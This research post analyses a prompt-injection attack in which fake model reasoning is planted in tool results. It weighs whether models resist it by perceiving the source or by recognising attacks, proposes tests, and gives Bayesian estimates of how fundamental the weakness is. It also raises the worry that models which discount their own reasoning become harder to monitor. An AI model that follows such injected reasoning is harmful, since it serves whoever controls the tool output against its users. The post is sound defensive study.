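In an extended write-up, Ye and colleagues say that the leading closed models now mostly resist fake reasoning, but apparently by learning to discount their own reasoning too. Charles Ye, commenting as charlescye, suspects that heavy training against attacks generally has this effect. That could be a serious drawback, because a model that discounts its own reasoning may no longer act on the conclusions it writes down, and people who monitor that reasoning would learn less from it.

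The examples from GPT-5.6 fit both accounts. In one, the model reasons that it must ignore the injected text because tool output is untrusted, which sounds like correct perception of the source. In another, it dismisses the instructions as "weird", which sounds more like recognition. A model's stated reasons may also be incomplete.

Better resistance to unfamiliar attacks does not decide between the accounts either, since general suspicion would produce it too. The two explanations do make different predictions for other tests:

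| Test | If GPT-5.6 perceives the source correctly | If it only recognises attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Apply role probes to fake reasoning in a tool result | The probe identifies a tool result | The probe still identifies the model's reasoning |
| Plant fake reasoning with a harmless aim, such as ending the answer with a certain word | The model ignores it | The model often follows it |
| Reword the model's real reasoning in an unusual style | The model still relies on it | The model often distrusts it |

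Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to evaluate defences. OpenAI has the weights of both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, so it could run all three tests on each. Anyone who can put text in a tool result could try the harmless test, which doesn't require access to the weights.

### How fundamental is it?

GPT-Red's discovery changes the answer by a different amount for each of the three meanings of fundamental. The figures below are judgements that readers can replace with their own. They are based on an 80% chance that GPT-Red would find the attack independently if the claim in question is true, and a 90% chance that it would find the attack if a common source had already supplied the idea.

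If the claim is false, the chance that GPT-Red would still find the attack depends on which claim it is. OpenAI's models were already known to be vulnerable, so GPT-Red could easily have found the attack even if most other developers' models resisted it. For the claim that the weakness is widespread, the estimated chance is therefore 50% without a common source and 80% with one. For the claim that it comes from how developers train models to tell sources apart, the estimates are 30% and 70%. Whether a weakness is hard to fix has little effect on whether a search finds it, so the discovery barely changes the probability that this one is hard to fix.

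| Claim about the weakness | Confidence before GPT-Red | After, with no common source | After, with a 50% chance of one | After, with a certain common source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread among reasoning models of 2025 | 80% | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| Comes from how developers train models | 60% | 80% | 72% | 66% |
| Hard to fix at its root | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For example, with a 50% chance of a common source, the likelihood ratio for the claim about training is 0.85 ÷ 0.50 = 1.7, which raises confidence from 60% to 72%.

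A common source seems more likely than not. The attack had been public since early 2025, at least two teams had used a version of it in a contest run by OpenAI, and OpenAI later trained the model that GPT-Red started from. The attack appeared late in GPT-Red's training, which is weak evidence against a common source. With a 70% chance of a common source, confidence that the weakness comes from training is 69%. Most of that confidence comes from the experiments on style and perceived roles.

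The starting figure of 60% reflects strong evidence that style matters and weaker evidence that it matters because of perceived role. If Mogford's doubts are right, fake reasoning could still work through some other mechanism that training created, but the broader theory of role confusion would lose much of its support.

OpenAI has largely fixed this weakness, at least against the form of the attack that its own attacker produces. The underlying confusion may be harder to remove if, as Ye suspects, models learn what each role sounds like during pretraining, before safety training begins.
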